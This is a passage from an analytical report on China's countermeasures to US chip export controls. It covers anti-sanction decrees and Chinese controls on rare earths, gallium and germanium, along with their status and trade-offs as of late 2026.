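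The decrees are more likely to affect decisions that American law leaves to the company. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers had dropped Chinese customers they were still allowed to serve. Beijing could now investigate a supplier that does this out of caution, so suppliers may stop only the sales that American law prohibits. The controls would then cost suppliers less but also withhold less from China.

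China has used such powers sparingly. On 2 May it ordered Chinese companies, under older rules, not to comply with American sanctions on five oil refiners. On 19 August the justice ministry, working with the commerce ministry, applied Decree 835 to the EU's methods in an investigation of the online retailer JD.com. Neither case concerned chips. But on 30 November American agencies warned that six Chinese decrees could expose companies to penalties for following US export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn Six Chinese Decrees Could Raise Compliance and Supply-Chain Risks* (2026).

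### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

China's limits on minerals have done more than its decrees to change American policy. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets that position wafers in chipmaking machines. Gallium compounds go into lasers, radio equipment and power electronics, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses. AI processors are mostly silicon, but data centres and chip factories need many of these other products. The main limits stood as follows in early December 2026:

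| Limit | When China introduced it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports of dual-use goods to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
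| Wider rare-earth controls, some covering goods made abroad | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The truce is narrower than headlines about a lifted ban suggest. The commerce ministry's order, *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025), suspended only the second clause of the December 2024 controls. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) confirms that the licensing system and the ban on exports to military users remain. Officials can therefore still delay a shipment without ending the truce.

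China's October 2025 export controls borrowed from the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. Chinese officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI with potential military uses. Beijing suspended the controls before most of the rules on foreign-made goods took effect. If Beijing reinstates them, ASML could need permission from the Dutch, American and Chinese governments to sell a scanner in Taiwan.

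China has also started to forbid people in other countries from passing on its goods. When it banned exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organisations in June 2026, it extended the ban to anyone abroad who supplied them with such goods from China (translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, 2026). China will struggle to enforce this, as the United States does with smuggled chips, and a few grams of gallium are even harder to trace than a server.

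Chinese limits on mineral exports put pressure on Western controls by hurting industries that have nothing to do with AI. A carmaker that can't get magnets will press Washington to settle, whatever its view on selling chips to China. In 2025, the United States ended its limits on chip-design software and suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of deals over rare earths. Controls that officials can trade away this way may not last long enough to cause much delay.

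But Beijing has not been able to stop every new restriction. BIS issued its rule on rented chips days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's commerce ministry said the rule broke the two leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. It still extended the pause on the gallium and germanium ban on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing may be saving the threat for January. The Affiliates Rule and the wider rare-earth controls are due to return after 10 January, so each government will have something to offer the other.

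China's export restrictions also risk building up foreign competitors, as US chip controls do. After China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan helped finance an Australian producer and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60, though this took around a decade. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro et al., 2025) found that innovation and exports surged outside China in industries that use a lot of rare earths after China imposed its restrictions.

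Gallium shows how slow it can be to replace Chinese supply. Prices rose sharply after China began requiring export licences in August 2023, and Western governments paid for new refining projects. Yet Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) cites American government figures that put China's share of world supply at 99 per cent in 2024, with the same estimate for 2025.
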